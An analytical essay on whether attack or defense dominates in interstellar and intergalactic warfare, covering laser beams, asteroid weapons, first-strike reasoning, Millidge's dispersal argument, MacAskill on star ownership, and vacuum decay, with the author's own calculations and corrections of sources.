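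Even small laser arrays can be dangerous at short range. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes Adam Hibberd's calculations of how far from Earth laser arrays built to push spacecraft would have to be kept. To meet his limit of 100 watts per square meter at the ground, less than a tenth of full sunlight, an array ten meters on a side would have to be farther away than the Moon.

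The largest long-range beam would use a swarm of collectors around a star. Science-fiction writers call it a Nicoll-Dyson beam, and Orion's Arm, an online encyclopedia of an invented future, gives it a range of several tens of light-years. Focusing would not limit the beam, because an emitter about seven kilometers wide, using infrared light of one micrometer, could keep the spot to the size of the Earth at ten light-years. The emitter would have to be far larger, though, to handle a star's power without melting. A beam with the Sun's whole output would deliver enough energy in 1.5 seconds to heat the oceans by 100°C. Killing everything would take longer because the beam would hit only one side of the planet.

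Beren imagines swarms across a galaxy combining their beams into 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide in the next galaxy. According to the post, the Earth's binding energy is 10³² joules, so this beam would vaporize it in ten microseconds. But delivering 10³² joules at 10³⁵ watts takes a millisecond, a hundred times as long, and the more exact figure of 2.5 × 10³² joules takes 2.5 milliseconds. The error doesn't affect the argument, since nobody could react in a millisecond either.

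The size of the emitters matters more. Beren mentions widths of thousands of kilometers. An attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, would need an emitter about 80 million kilometers wide, half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to focus a beam on a spot 300 kilometers wide. A swarm around a star could be that large. A 5,000-kilometer emitter would produce a spot nearly five million kilometers wide, and only about one part in 140,000 of the energy would hit the Earth. The attack would still be possible, but it would use 140,000 times as much energy as Beren's figures suggest.

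Beren also points out that a civilization might build such arrays to send power between its own stars. The cost of one attack would then be mostly the energy. A party that had to build the swarm first would spend far more, so beams are of little use to a small extortionist who doesn't own a star.

### Turning asteroids into weapons

An attacker can save most of the energy by using an object that is already moving. Sagan and Ostro, with two colleagues, calculated that nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. A two-kilogram projectile at 0.9c has about the same energy. An impact at their threshold for global catastrophe would release nearly 1,700 times as much energy as the explosions.

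Some weapons scientists wanted to develop nuclear explosives for pushing dangerous asteroids away from the Earth. Sagan and Ostro replied that anyone who could do that could also aim harmless asteroids at it, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. They wrote that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. Of the roughly 100 large asteroids then known to cross the Earth's orbit, only about one per century would pass close enough to use. But they thought there were about 2,000, and once astronomers had found nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one. Sagan compared the danger to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts how its people drained a marsh for their health and so removed the barrier that had kept their enemies out.

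Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid or comet impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years. Deflection technology would make people less safe if the chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact were higher than one in 500,000 per year, even if it prevented every natural one. They thought the chance was probably much higher, and cited Hitler's order to destroy Germany in 1945 as evidence that some leaders would not be deterred. They recommended cataloging asteroids, at a cost of about $300 million, but waiting to develop ways to move them until somebody found one on a collision course, which would probably leave decades to prepare. Comets from the outer solar system might give only months of warning, but they doubted that anyone could afford a defense against those.

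Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* accepts that technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them at Earth, but argues that this is not a worry. A state may not want such a weapon, because it is slow and an impact large enough to end agriculture would starve the attacker's people too. Sagan and Ostro themselves noted that many countries would be watching an asteroid like 1991 OA, and that steering it would take several explosions. A smaller asteroid could do more limited damage, and Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* suggests that a skilled attacker could aim one at a particular city or farming region.

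Larger asteroids are also much harder to move. In an earlier post, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), Beren called it "relatively trivial" for an independent spacefaring power to send a ten-kilometer asteroid at the Earth. Such an asteroid weighs about 1.4 trillion tons, and changing its speed by one meter per second would take about 300 million tons of propellant, even with the best chemical rockets. Nuclear explosives would weigh less, but moving the asteroid would be trivial only for a power with a very large industry in space.

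### Whether it pays to strike first

If one shot can destroy a planet without warning, a civilization might decide to destroy its neighbors before they can do the same to it. This idea grew out of attempts to explain why we have found no sign of other civilizations in the galaxy. In "The Great Silence" (1983), the scientist and novelist David Brin reviewed the existing explanations. One was that a civilization had built self-copying probes that destroy any civilization whose radio signals they detect. One civilization doing this once would be enough to silence the galaxy.

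In Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995), aliens use relativistic projectiles to kill nearly everyone on Earth. They reason that any species will put its own survival first, that a species that dominates its planet will be alert and, when necessary, ruthless, and that it will assume the same of others. In Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), every civilization wants to survive and grow, but the universe contains a limited amount of matter. No civilization can be sure what another intends, and a weak one may quickly become strong. Each therefore hides, like a hunter in a dark forest, and attacks any other it finds.

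Gwern's *Colder Wars* compares this reasoning with early Cold War proposals that the United States attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. The essay argues that the mutual deterrence which later kept the peace would not work in space, and that preemptive strikes there are "nigh-guaranteed."

The argument depends less on cheap attacks than it seems to. Suppose p is the chance that a neighbor will strike if left alone, q is the chance that a first strike fails and the neighbor retaliates, and s is the cost of striking. If being hit means a loss of L either way, striking first pays only when

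pL > s + qL

If weapons are so cheap that s hardly matters, this reduces to p > q. A civilization that thinks its neighbor has one chance in 1,000 of attacking would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of destroying every weapon the neighbor had, including any hidden ones. Other civilizations might also see the strike and conclude that the attacker was dangerous, which would add to q. Striking first looks rational in the novels because their premise is that p is high and q is close to zero. The calculation also leaves out the victims' lives and anything the two sides might gain from trading.

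Beren sees the Earth's survival as some evidence against this picture. Forests and reefs have been visible from space for hundreds of millions of years, and a mature civilization in a nearby galaxy could build telescopes to see them. If anybody within range destroyed living planets on sight, they would have had plenty of time to destroy this one. But the Earth's survival tells us much less about attackers who wait for signs of technology, because strong radio signals have been leaving the Earth for only about a century. A civilization more than 50 light-years away that fired as soon as it heard them could not have hit us yet.

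## Whether defense wins at technological maturity

A few seconds of a star's output can sterilize a planet, but only if the planet follows a predictable path and nobody interferes. In his 2025 post about a war between two galaxies, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a defender who dodges and interferes would have a large advantage over an equally strong attacker.

He places the defender in the Milky Way and the attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each is technologically mature and uses the energy of its whole galaxy. He assumes that known physics holds, so nothing can travel faster than light. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, retold the argument in a 2026 video. Wiblin thinks that whether attack or defense wins probably decides whether the far future is mostly peaceful or mostly violent, because few would start wars if they stood to lose more than they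 gained.

### Beams, projectiles and invasion fleets

A beam gives no warning, because no signal can outrun light, but the attacker can't steer it after firing. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but a space habitat that occasionally changes course does not. In Millidge's scenario, the defender therefore moves away from stars, extracts their hydrogen and shares it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats follow irregular orbits, which makes them hard to target, and the defender treats anything that has to stay near a star as expendable.

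Relativistic projectiles are slower than beams, but they can carry sensors and small engines and search for targets as they approach. Suppose a projectile moving at 0.9c detects a habitat 1,000 light-years ahead and 160 billion kilometers to one side of its path. It can hit the habitat by changing its sideways speed by about 4.5 kilometers per second. Millidge's defender responds with telescopes and radar stations far outside the galaxy, clouds of dust across the likely approaches, and lasers that push projectiles off course.

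Only invasion ships can capture anything, but Millidge thinks they are the weakest weapon because they have to stop. A rocket needs as much fuel per kilogram to stop as to get up to speed, and the attacker has to launch the stopping fuel too. Wiblin says that the means of slowing down roughly double what the attacker must launch. That estimate is too low for stopping from 0.9c, which would multiply the launch mass by more than four even for an ideal rocket with exhaust of pure light.

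*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, points out that a ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas between the stars. But the ship would still have to shed its kinetic energy. A 1,000-ton ship that took 1,000 years to stop from 0.9c would give off nearly four trillion watts the whole time, about a fifth of the power humanity uses. It would then face defenders who had watched it coming for centuries and had all their industry nearby.

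Millidge expects an attacker to begin with beams and projectiles timed to arrive together. Projectiles travelling at 0.9c would have to leave about 278,000 years before the beams. After firing the beams, the attacker would have to keep firing blind for five million years before seeing what they had hit. Millidge concludes that such a war would consume more than the other galaxy was worth.

### How much warning a projectile gives

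If somebody launches a projectile from distance d at speed v, light from the launch reaches the target after d/c and the projectile arrives after d/v. The longest possible warning is the difference:

d(1/v − 1/c)

| Distance | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c | Warning at 0.9999c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 250 years |
| 10 light-years | 13 months | 37 days | 8.8 hours |
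| 1 light-hour | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000 years for the first figure, which is close enough for their purposes. Speed matters far more. Near the speed of light, doubling the energy of each kilogram cuts the warning time to about a quarter. Going from 0.9c to 0.9999c takes 54 times as much energy and leaves less than a thousandth of the warning time. The extra speed has another drawback for the attacker, because every grain of dust on the way also hits 54 times as hard.

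These warning times assume that the defender sees the launch. If the defender first notices the projectile closer to home, d is that shorter distance. Distant outposts help only by spotting the projectile earlier, because their messages travel at the speed of light, which is only slightly faster than the projectile. The critique of Millidge mistakenly gives the defender about 4,000 seconds of warning against a projectile at 0.9c that is one light-hour away. That is the flight time, but the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, which leaves about 400 seconds of warning.

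### How far a target can drift

Beams give no warning, so the defender has to rely on being somewhere unexpected. Suppose a habitat drifts at 1 meter per second, a slow walking pace, in a direction the attacker can't predict. If the attacker is 2.5 million light-years away, five million years pass between the light leaving the habitat and the beam arriving. In that time the habitat could move 160 billion kilometers, about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the attacker is only ten light-years away, the delay is 20 years and the habitat moves 630,000 kilometers, less than twice the distance to the Moon.

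To be sure of a hit, the attacker has to cover the whole circle where the habitat might be. We can count how many beam spots with a radius of 100 kilometers would fill that circle. We can also estimate the energy, assuming that destroying a habitat takes a billion joules per square meter, enough to boil away more than a centimeter of steel.

| Attacker's distance | Delay | Drift | Radius to cover | Beam spots | Energy, as time of the Sun's output |
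|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 1 m/s | 160 billion km | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6,500 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 1 km/s | 17 light-years | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 billion years |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 1 m/s | 630,000 km | 40 million | 3 seconds |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 1 km/s | 630 million km | 4 × 10¹³ | 38 days |
| Half a light-hour | 1 hour | 1 km/s | 3,600 km | 1,300 | 0.1 milliseconds |

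The area an attacker must cover grows with the square of both the delay and the drift speed, so a habitat that drifts 1,000 times as fast takes a million times as much energy to hit. Speeding up a trillion-ton habitat from 1 meter to 1 kilometer per second takes at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules. An attacker ten light-years away would have to add about 10³³ joules to offset that, more than two trillion times as much.

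Changing course too often wastes some of this advantage. Millidge recommends a change every few thousand years. A habitat that picked a new random direction every 5,000 years would often double back. After five million years, it would typically be only a thirtieth as far from its starting point as one that kept to a single secret course, so the attacker would have only a thousandth as much area to search. The habitat could make up for this by moving about 30 times as fast.

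The table also shows why Millidge's result doesn't automatically apply to neighboring stars. Moving at walking pace is a good defense against an attack from Andromeda but nearly useless against one from the next star. Millidge says attack and defense are much more finely balanced between solar systems, though he thinks the defender keeps a small advantage.

Anders Sandberg argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, that the balance between attack and defense depends on distance. A missile fired at somebody on Mars takes months to arrive, so the target has time to move. In Earth orbit, everything is close and moves fast, which makes lasers, missiles and debris very dangerous. He thinks war between neighboring solar systems might become easier again once civilizations get good at interstellar travel, but harder at the scale of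 a galaxy. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries everyone out of each other's reach. He calls the overall picture very unclear.

Spreading out may help defenders even close to the Earth. Inkstick, writing about Ukraine's use of the Starlink network, argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are moving the balance in orbit decisively toward defense. An attacker who could once blind an army by destroying a few large satellites now has to destroy thousands of small ones. But debris from the first satellites destroyed might wreck the rest, without the attacker having to target them.

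### Knocking a projectile off course

A projectile that can steer needs a different response. Wiblin argues that the defender has an advantage because launching a projectile takes much more energy than deflecting it. The defender doesn't have to absorb the projectile's energy, because space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly hit nothing else.

Suppose Earth's defenders detect an iron projectile from light it gave off one light-year away. At 0.9c, it will arrive 41 days after they detect it. If they fire a laser at once, the light meets the projectile about halfway, with 21 days left. Shifting its path by 10,000 kilometers, enough to miss the planet, then takes a sideways speed of 5.4 meters per second. The laser can supply this by boiling a little over one percent of the projectile's mass off one side, since the escaping vapor pushes it the other way.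 Even if 99 percent of the laser light misses, the attacker has used about ten billion times as much energy as the defenders.

A steerable projectile could correct such a small push with a little fuel. The defender can instead burn out its sensors, as Millidge suggests, or vaporize the projectile. Vaporizing iron takes about eight million joules per kilogram, so even if only one percent of the laser light hits, the attacker uses more than 100 million times as much energy as the defender. A mirror that reflected 99.9 percent of the light that hits would lower that ratio to about 100,000.

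Vaporizing the projectile works only if the vapor has time to spread, because the vapor would keep flying at 0.9c with all of its energy. In 21 days it would spread over more than a million kilometers, and less than a ten-thousandth of it would hit the Earth.

The anonymous critique argues that deflection is harder than this. It estimates that pushing a million-ton projectile sideways at 25 meters per second takes around 10²⁰ joules, and objects that this is more than a nudge. But launching that projectile at 0.9c takes at least 10²⁶ joules, so even on these figures the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender.

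The defender's main problem is seeing the projectile in time. If Earth's defenders notice it when it is only a light-hour away, their laser light reaches it 210 seconds before impact. For 99 percent of the material to miss the planet, the laser would have to blast it apart at about 300 kilometers per second. This takes about 30,000 times as much energy as boiling it, though still less than a hundred-thousandth of the launch energy. If the projectile were traveling at 0.9999c, the laser light would reach it a fifth of a second before impact, and no amount of energy could make that much of the material miss.

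Dust could help a defender who detects a projectile late, because the projectile supplies the energy of the collision. At 0.9c, even a gram of dust would hit it with the energy of a nuclear bomb. A shell of dust one light-hour from the Earth, with a gram over each square meter, would be in the path of an attack from any direction. But the shell would weigh a fifth as much as the Moon, and gravity would pull it out of place. Dust therefore makes more sense for a defender who already knows roughly where the projectiles will come from.

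### The price of being hard to hit

The main drawback of spreading out, as Millidge advises, is probably slower thinking. Two parts of a computer 10,000 kilometers apart can exchange a message and a reply in 0.07 seconds. The exchange takes nearly 17 minutes if they are as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, and two years if they are a light-year apart. A calculation that needs a million successive exchanges would take less than a day at 10,000 kilometers and two million years at a light-year. Millidge therefore thinks the most powerful minds would have to be dense, which would make them good targets. A civilization can't wait for an attack and then scatter, because a beam gives it no time.

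A civilization seems to lose less by giving up fixed power plants. Lifting hydrogen off the surface of a star like the Sun takes about 2 × 10¹¹ joules per kilogram, roughly 0.03 percent of what fusing it would release. A habitat that used a trillion watts for a billion years would need about 50 billion tons of hydrogen, which a trillion-ton habitat could carry. But taking the Sun apart using only its own light would take tens of millions of years, although a civilization could go faster by fusing some of the hydrogen it had already lifted. Until it finished, its power supply would be in a place any attacker could find.

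Some valued things can't be moved without losing much of what people value about them. The Earth is one, for anyone who cares about its forests and oceans as they are. Millidge says that it might be possible to shield a fixed target against a long beam attack, but that the shield could weigh as much as several stars. He also suggests hiding important things in the shadow of a large black hole. According to the critique, however, a black hole bends light inward and can focus it behind the hole, so part of the shadow would be unusually bright.

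The resources needed to destroy a civilization depend on how much it fears attack. One that expects peace will build dense minds around bright stars, which will make it easy to destroy. The exchange ratios above therefore describe what a mature civilization *could* achieve, which may not be what it would choose.

### Large attacks, hidden attacks and head starts

An attacker with a galaxy's energy could send trillions of projectiles, which might split into smaller ones near their targets. Lasers are better suited to stopping these than interceptor missiles because they can be fired repeatedly. However, each laser can hit only a limited number of targets at once. It can hit them in turn if it has weeks of warning, but a thousand arriving in the same second might overwhelm it.

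Saturation is much worse for a planet than for a dispersed population. Suppose a defense stops all but one projectile in 1,000. If 1,000 come toward the Earth, one gets through on average, and that may be enough to destroy it. If the same 1,000 come toward a trillion separate habitats, the civilization loses one habitat on average.

Hiding the projectiles looks more promising for the attacker. Each could fly cold and dark, especially between galaxies, where gas with about one atom per cubic meter would warm a blunt projectile at 0.9c to roughly 40 degrees above absolute zero. Inside the galaxy, the gas is about a million times denser, and the front of the projectile would glow red at around 900°C. A long needle would stay much cooler, because it meets less gas for its weight and has more surface to radiate from. Millidge expects the defender to win this contest between hiding and detection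 eventually, but says there is no guarantee. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, since almost everything else in it depends on early detection.

Millidge also assumes that both sides have equal resources. The critique is too harsh in calling his result circular on the grounds that opponents are normally unequal. At technological maturity neither side can have better technology, so they can differ only in resources. If deflecting a projectile takes a millionth of the energy needed to launch it, an attacker would need roughly a million times the defender's resources to win through greater resources alone. One civilization might hold a million galaxies while another held one, but most of those galaxies would be much farther away than Andromeda.

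A head start matters more before technological maturity. A young civilization on one planet, like humanity, has no lasers around its star and no habitats on secret courses, so an old one could destroy it with few resources. Wiblin thinks such an attack is very unlikely in the next 1,000 years, because nobody has attacked in the past billion years and people could put backups of civilization on random orbits around the Sun within those 1,000 years.

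Nobody can calculate what undiscovered physics would do. If someone could bring one end of a wormhole to another galaxy, invaders would no longer have supply lines millions of years long, but defenders could use wormholes to send help just as quickly. If someone could set off a collapse of space that spread at nearly the speed of light, distance and deflection would be irrelevant. Millidge sets such possibilities aside, so his argument shows that defense wins under the physics we know but gives little reason to think that new physics would also favor defense.

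### Who would keep the stars

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that events this century could shape the whole future, partly because star systems may be very hard to take from their owners. He accepts that defense has never stayed dominant for long, but if it is dominant once nobody can invent new weapons, whoever holds a star system could keep it indefinitely.

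The first division of the stars would then matter enormously, even if owners later sold or gave away some systems. The groups that are strongest when settlement begins would keep nearly everything if whoever arrives first becomes the owner, and the richest would if the systems are auctioned. MacAskill adds that the division could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technology. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it.

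His argument is about capture, and it has to establish less than Millidge's because an owner keeps a star as long as nobody else can move in. An attacker ten light-years away might wreck the solar collectors around the star in a few seconds, but would then have to get ships there, braking in full view, before the owner's surviving machines rebuilt the collectors. Rebuilding could take about three decades, by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate.

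Even if star systems are hard to capture, their first owners might not keep them. An owner whose collectors and planets are easy to destroy might give up one system to save the rest. MacAskill's conclusion therefore requires owners to be able to resist threats as well as invasions. It might still hold if everyone could threaten everyone else equally, but that would be because of deterrence, not because defense was easier.

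The philosopher Émile P. Torres is much more pessimistic about settling space. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres predicts that people who settle different worlds will become different species, partly by redesigning their own bodies and minds. Their cultures and beliefs will also diverge, until they no longer understand or trust one another. Torres expects each group to then arm out of fear, as states do in the security dilemma that Jervis described.

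On Earth, governments can stop neighbors from fighting. Torres doubts that any government could do this across space. A message to a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years, and a police ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take 80.

Torres thinks deterrence would fail as well. With billions of civilizations in range, the victim of an attack might never find out who launched it, and an attacker has no reason to fear retaliation against someone else. New defenses have also tended to appear later than the weapons they stop, and if those weapons can destroy a civilization, even a short period without a defense could be fatal. Frightened neighbors might then strike first, as they do in Liu Cixin's novel.

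In the academic paper behind that article, Torres concludes that we should delay settling space, and "the longer the delay, the better." The argument draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020). Deudney argues that large-scale expansion into the solar system would make catastrophe more likely, because rival settlements would have reasons to fight and the means to throw asteroids at one another.

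Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that Torres shows at most that we can't rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. It also suggests that isolation should make people safer, because neighbors usually fight over resources that both can reach, and a colony has little reason to care what somebody 200 light-years away is doing. This is a fair point about wars over resources, but it doesn't address the fear that could lead to a first strike.

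In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) replies in more physical terms to Torres, who had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The intended victims would have plenty of time to prepare, and scattering their stars might not destroy their industry.

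He also accuses Torres of treating all settlement alike, regardless of distance. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours. Messages between nearby stars would take years or decades, which he compares to communication in ancient empires. The delays would be long enough to have some of the effects Torres describes only across a galaxy or more.

Cirkovic is right that the speed of light wouldn't make a government of the solar system fail. But short delays also make attacks easier, as the table of aiming errors shows, so a common government is most needed at the distances where it is most practical. At the distances where Torres expects government to be hopeless, weapons also work badly unless their targets stay still. The greatest danger may be at intermediate distances, among neighboring stars, where messages take too long for a quick police response but a beam can still hit anything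 that drifts slowly.

Cirkovic also expects civilizations that are no longer biological to be much more peaceful, because aggression is a product of natural selection. He accepts that ideology could still cause wars, but says Torres has to show that it would be a major cause.

### Surviving an attack and being safe from one

Sandberg gives the example of an ideology that cares only about reducing suffering. A civilization that held it might want to take resources from neighbors who, by its standards, were causing pain, even if those neighbors thought their lives were good on balance. It would not consider whether the war would gain more resources than it used. Millidge accepts that such an attacker could bombard another galaxy more or less forever. Wiblin answers that such a war would be visible across the universe and might draw in others, and that an attacker with a definite goal could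 often achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

An attacker of this kind will not destroy a dispersed defender, but it could do a great deal of harm. Suppose a galaxy holds a trillion habitats, each with a million people, all drifting at 1 meter per second on secret courses. An attacker in Andromeda spends one percent of its galaxy's power, about 10³³ watts on Millidge's figures, for a million years. At the energy requirement worked out above, that is enough to destroy 400 million habitats. The attack kills 400 trillion people, which is 0.04 percent of the population, so the civilization easily survives.

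Millidge's strongest claim, that nobody can wipe out a prepared civilization, could therefore be true even if an attack caused losses greater than any in human history, and the prospect of such losses would be more than enough to make a threat effective. If the habitats drifted at 1 kilometer per second instead, the same attack would destroy 400 of them and kill 400 million people. The habitats would need very little extra fuel to reduce the harm to a millionth, but many victims would still concede something to prevent the attack.

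## Destruction that spreads by itself

A beam or a projectile destroys only what it hits, which is why an attacker in Andromeda could not finish off a trillion scattered habitats. Some attacks would spread by themselves, because each thing destroyed would supply the energy or material for destroying the next. The attacker would only have to start such an attack, so the attack cost, A, would be the same for a trillion habitats as for one. Epidemics are the familiar case, since each infected person's body makes more of the pathogen.

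Suppose hostile machines that capture a habitat turn it into 1,000 copies of themselves, and each copy flies to another habitat at random. If the defenses stop 99.91 percent of the copies, each captured habitat leads to the capture of R = 0.9 others on average. The attack then dies out after an average of

1/(1 − R) = 10 habitats

If the defenses stop only 99.89 percent, R is 1.1. About one attack in six then spreads widely and destroys roughly 18 percent of the habitats, or 176 billion out of a trillion.

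Guarding each habitat can therefore still work, but only if the guards keep R below 1. If no defense can do that, dispersal fails, because every new habitat gives the attack more to consume. The attacker can cancel the owner's spending on dispersal without spending anything more, so the exchange ratio for that spending is zero.

### A bubble in the vacuum

Vacuum decay is the extreme case, a hypothetical process in which empty space would be the fuel. In physics, a vacuum is a state in which the fields that fill space have settled at an energy minimum. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If a deeper valley lies beyond the next hill, the vacuum is metastable, or "false". Small disturbances don't change it, but a field can occasionally get through the hill by quantum tunneling, though it lacks the energy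 to climb over it.

The change would begin in a tiny bubble. Suppose the bubble's wall costs an energy σ for each unit of area, and each unit of volume converted to the lower-energy vacuum releases an energy ε. A bubble of radius r then has the energy

E = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

The bubble's energy rises until r reaches 2σ/ε and then falls. A bubble smaller than this shrinks and vanishes, while a larger one releases energy as it grows and so keeps growing. The 2026 post *Destroying the universe* compares this to the bubbles in a carbonated drink, which also keep growing only once they reach a certain size.

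The released energy would drive the wall outward at nearly the speed of light. The first light from the bubble would reach any point before the wall by at most the time light takes to cross the bubble's starting radius. If the bubble began smaller than an atom, anyone in its path would get less than a billionth of a billionth of a second of warning, and, as with a beam, distant outposts could not help.

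Atoms could not survive inside the bubble, because the laws that hold them together would be different. In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia considered whether some other kind of life might eventually arise there, but they found that gravity would probably make the inside collapse first.

Turner and Wilczek (1982) asked in *Is our vacuum metastable?* whether our vacuum might be of this kind. Current evidence suggests that it is. Under the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark imply that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has a lower-energy state at very high field values. But this result depends on applying the theory at energies about a million times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, and unknown particles or forces could change it.

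Even a metastable vacuum could last an extremely long time if nobody disturbed it. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018 that ours should last more than 10⁵⁸ years, with 95 percent confidence. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports on research suggesting that decay could happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, which makes no practical difference on this timescale.

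### Whether anyone could start one

Nobody knows how to trigger vacuum decay. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recounts how he and Martin Rees considered in 1983 whether future particle accelerators might do it by accident. They estimated that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had already collided with one another about 100,000 times at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more in the part of the universe that could have affected us. That is about seven million times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. None of these collisions had destroyed us, so Hut and Rees concluded that accelerators were safe.

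Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival doesn't show such catastrophes are rare, because even if they were common, anyone alive to ask about them would live somewhere that had escaped. They used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead. If bubbles often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough to produce late ones. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles struck a typical place once every 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be 0.1 percent.

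Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, that rate can't be inferred from the date when a surviving planet formed. This objection largely doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble would also prevent any planets from forming later in the same region. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's late formation only for vacuum decay.

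For other self-spreading disasters, the evidence comes from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. One such disaster is a chain reaction of strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. This has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. All this evidence covers only natural events, so it does not rule out a device that creates conditions that have never occurred in nature.

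Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that such a device would have to make about 1,000 Higgs bosons overlap in a tiny region. According to *Destroying the universe*, their total energy would be less than a kilojoule, which is less than a burning match gives off.

The Higgs bosons would be hard to arrange. Strumia finds that the chance of a high-energy collision producing the arrangement falls exponentially with the number of bosons. If the exponent were exactly 1,000, the chance would be about one in 10⁴³⁴. Building the arrangement on purpose would take a wave of Higgs bosons converging from every direction at once. *Destroying the universe* considers making the bosons with beams of muons, heavy relatives of electrons. This would take an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, and the muons would have to arrive in a quantum state that nobody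 knows how to prepare.

Microscopic black holes might also trigger decay, though physicists disagree about this. With existing methods, making one by colliding two particles would take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that an advanced civilization might shrink the accelerator to the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system. Either machine would be far beyond the means of a small extortionist. A would not rise with the size of the target, but a vacuum decay weapon might still be the most expensive weapon ever built, even if it took less energy than any other.

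Physicists disagree about whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) invited 105 physicists to answer a survey for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, and 20 did. On average, they gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable. Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable, eleven answered zero and five answered 90 percent or more. Four of the eleven reasoned that anything a civilization could do would already have happened naturally. The five reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow.

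The survey reports an average of 18.8 percent for this second question, but the individual answers it describes would average at least 25 percent. An average isn't very informative here anyway, because most people answered either "impossible" or "almost certain".

*Destroying the universe* also gives a figure of about 25 percent, for the chance that our vacuum is metastable and somebody could deliberately destroy it. This is the product of a series of personal guesses, including an 80 percent chance that quantum gravity makes our vacuum metastable and a 20 percent chance that anyone could exploit this. The figure shows little more than that one well-informed person can't rule the weapon out.

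### How far a bubble could reach

Sandberg thinks even vacuum decay would be only a local problem, because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that light leaving here today will never reach those now beyond the cosmic event horizon, about 16.5 billion light-years away. A bubble can't travel faster than light, so one that started here today would eventually destroy less than 5 percent of the volume astronomers can observe.

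But "local" still covers all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate our descendants could reach. Settlers can't reach a galaxy that light from here will never reach, so a bubble could follow them anywhere they went, and their best chance of escaping it would be a head start.

*Destroying the universe* models this race. In its simplest version, settlers spread at the speed of light, and some galaxies trigger decay as soon as settlers arrive. Let n be the expected number of triggers inside the horizon, and let r be a galaxy's distance from the starting point as a fraction of the distance to the horizon. The galaxy escapes every bubble with probability

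e^(−n(1 − r²)/8)

If n is ten, about 64 percent of the settled galaxies survive. If n is 1,000, only about 1.2 percent do, nearly all of them close to the edge, where the settlers keep ahead of the bubbles. Fewer galaxies survive if the settlers travel more slowly. If each trigger came a million years after settlement, settlers would need to travel at more than 99.994 percent of the speed of light to stay ahead.

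### Machines that copy themselves

Self-replicating machines are much more likely to be possible than vacuum decay, since bacteria already copy themselves. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram and its copies doubled in number every twenty minutes, as *E. coli* can, they would outweigh everything alive on Earth after 100 doublings, or about 33 hours.

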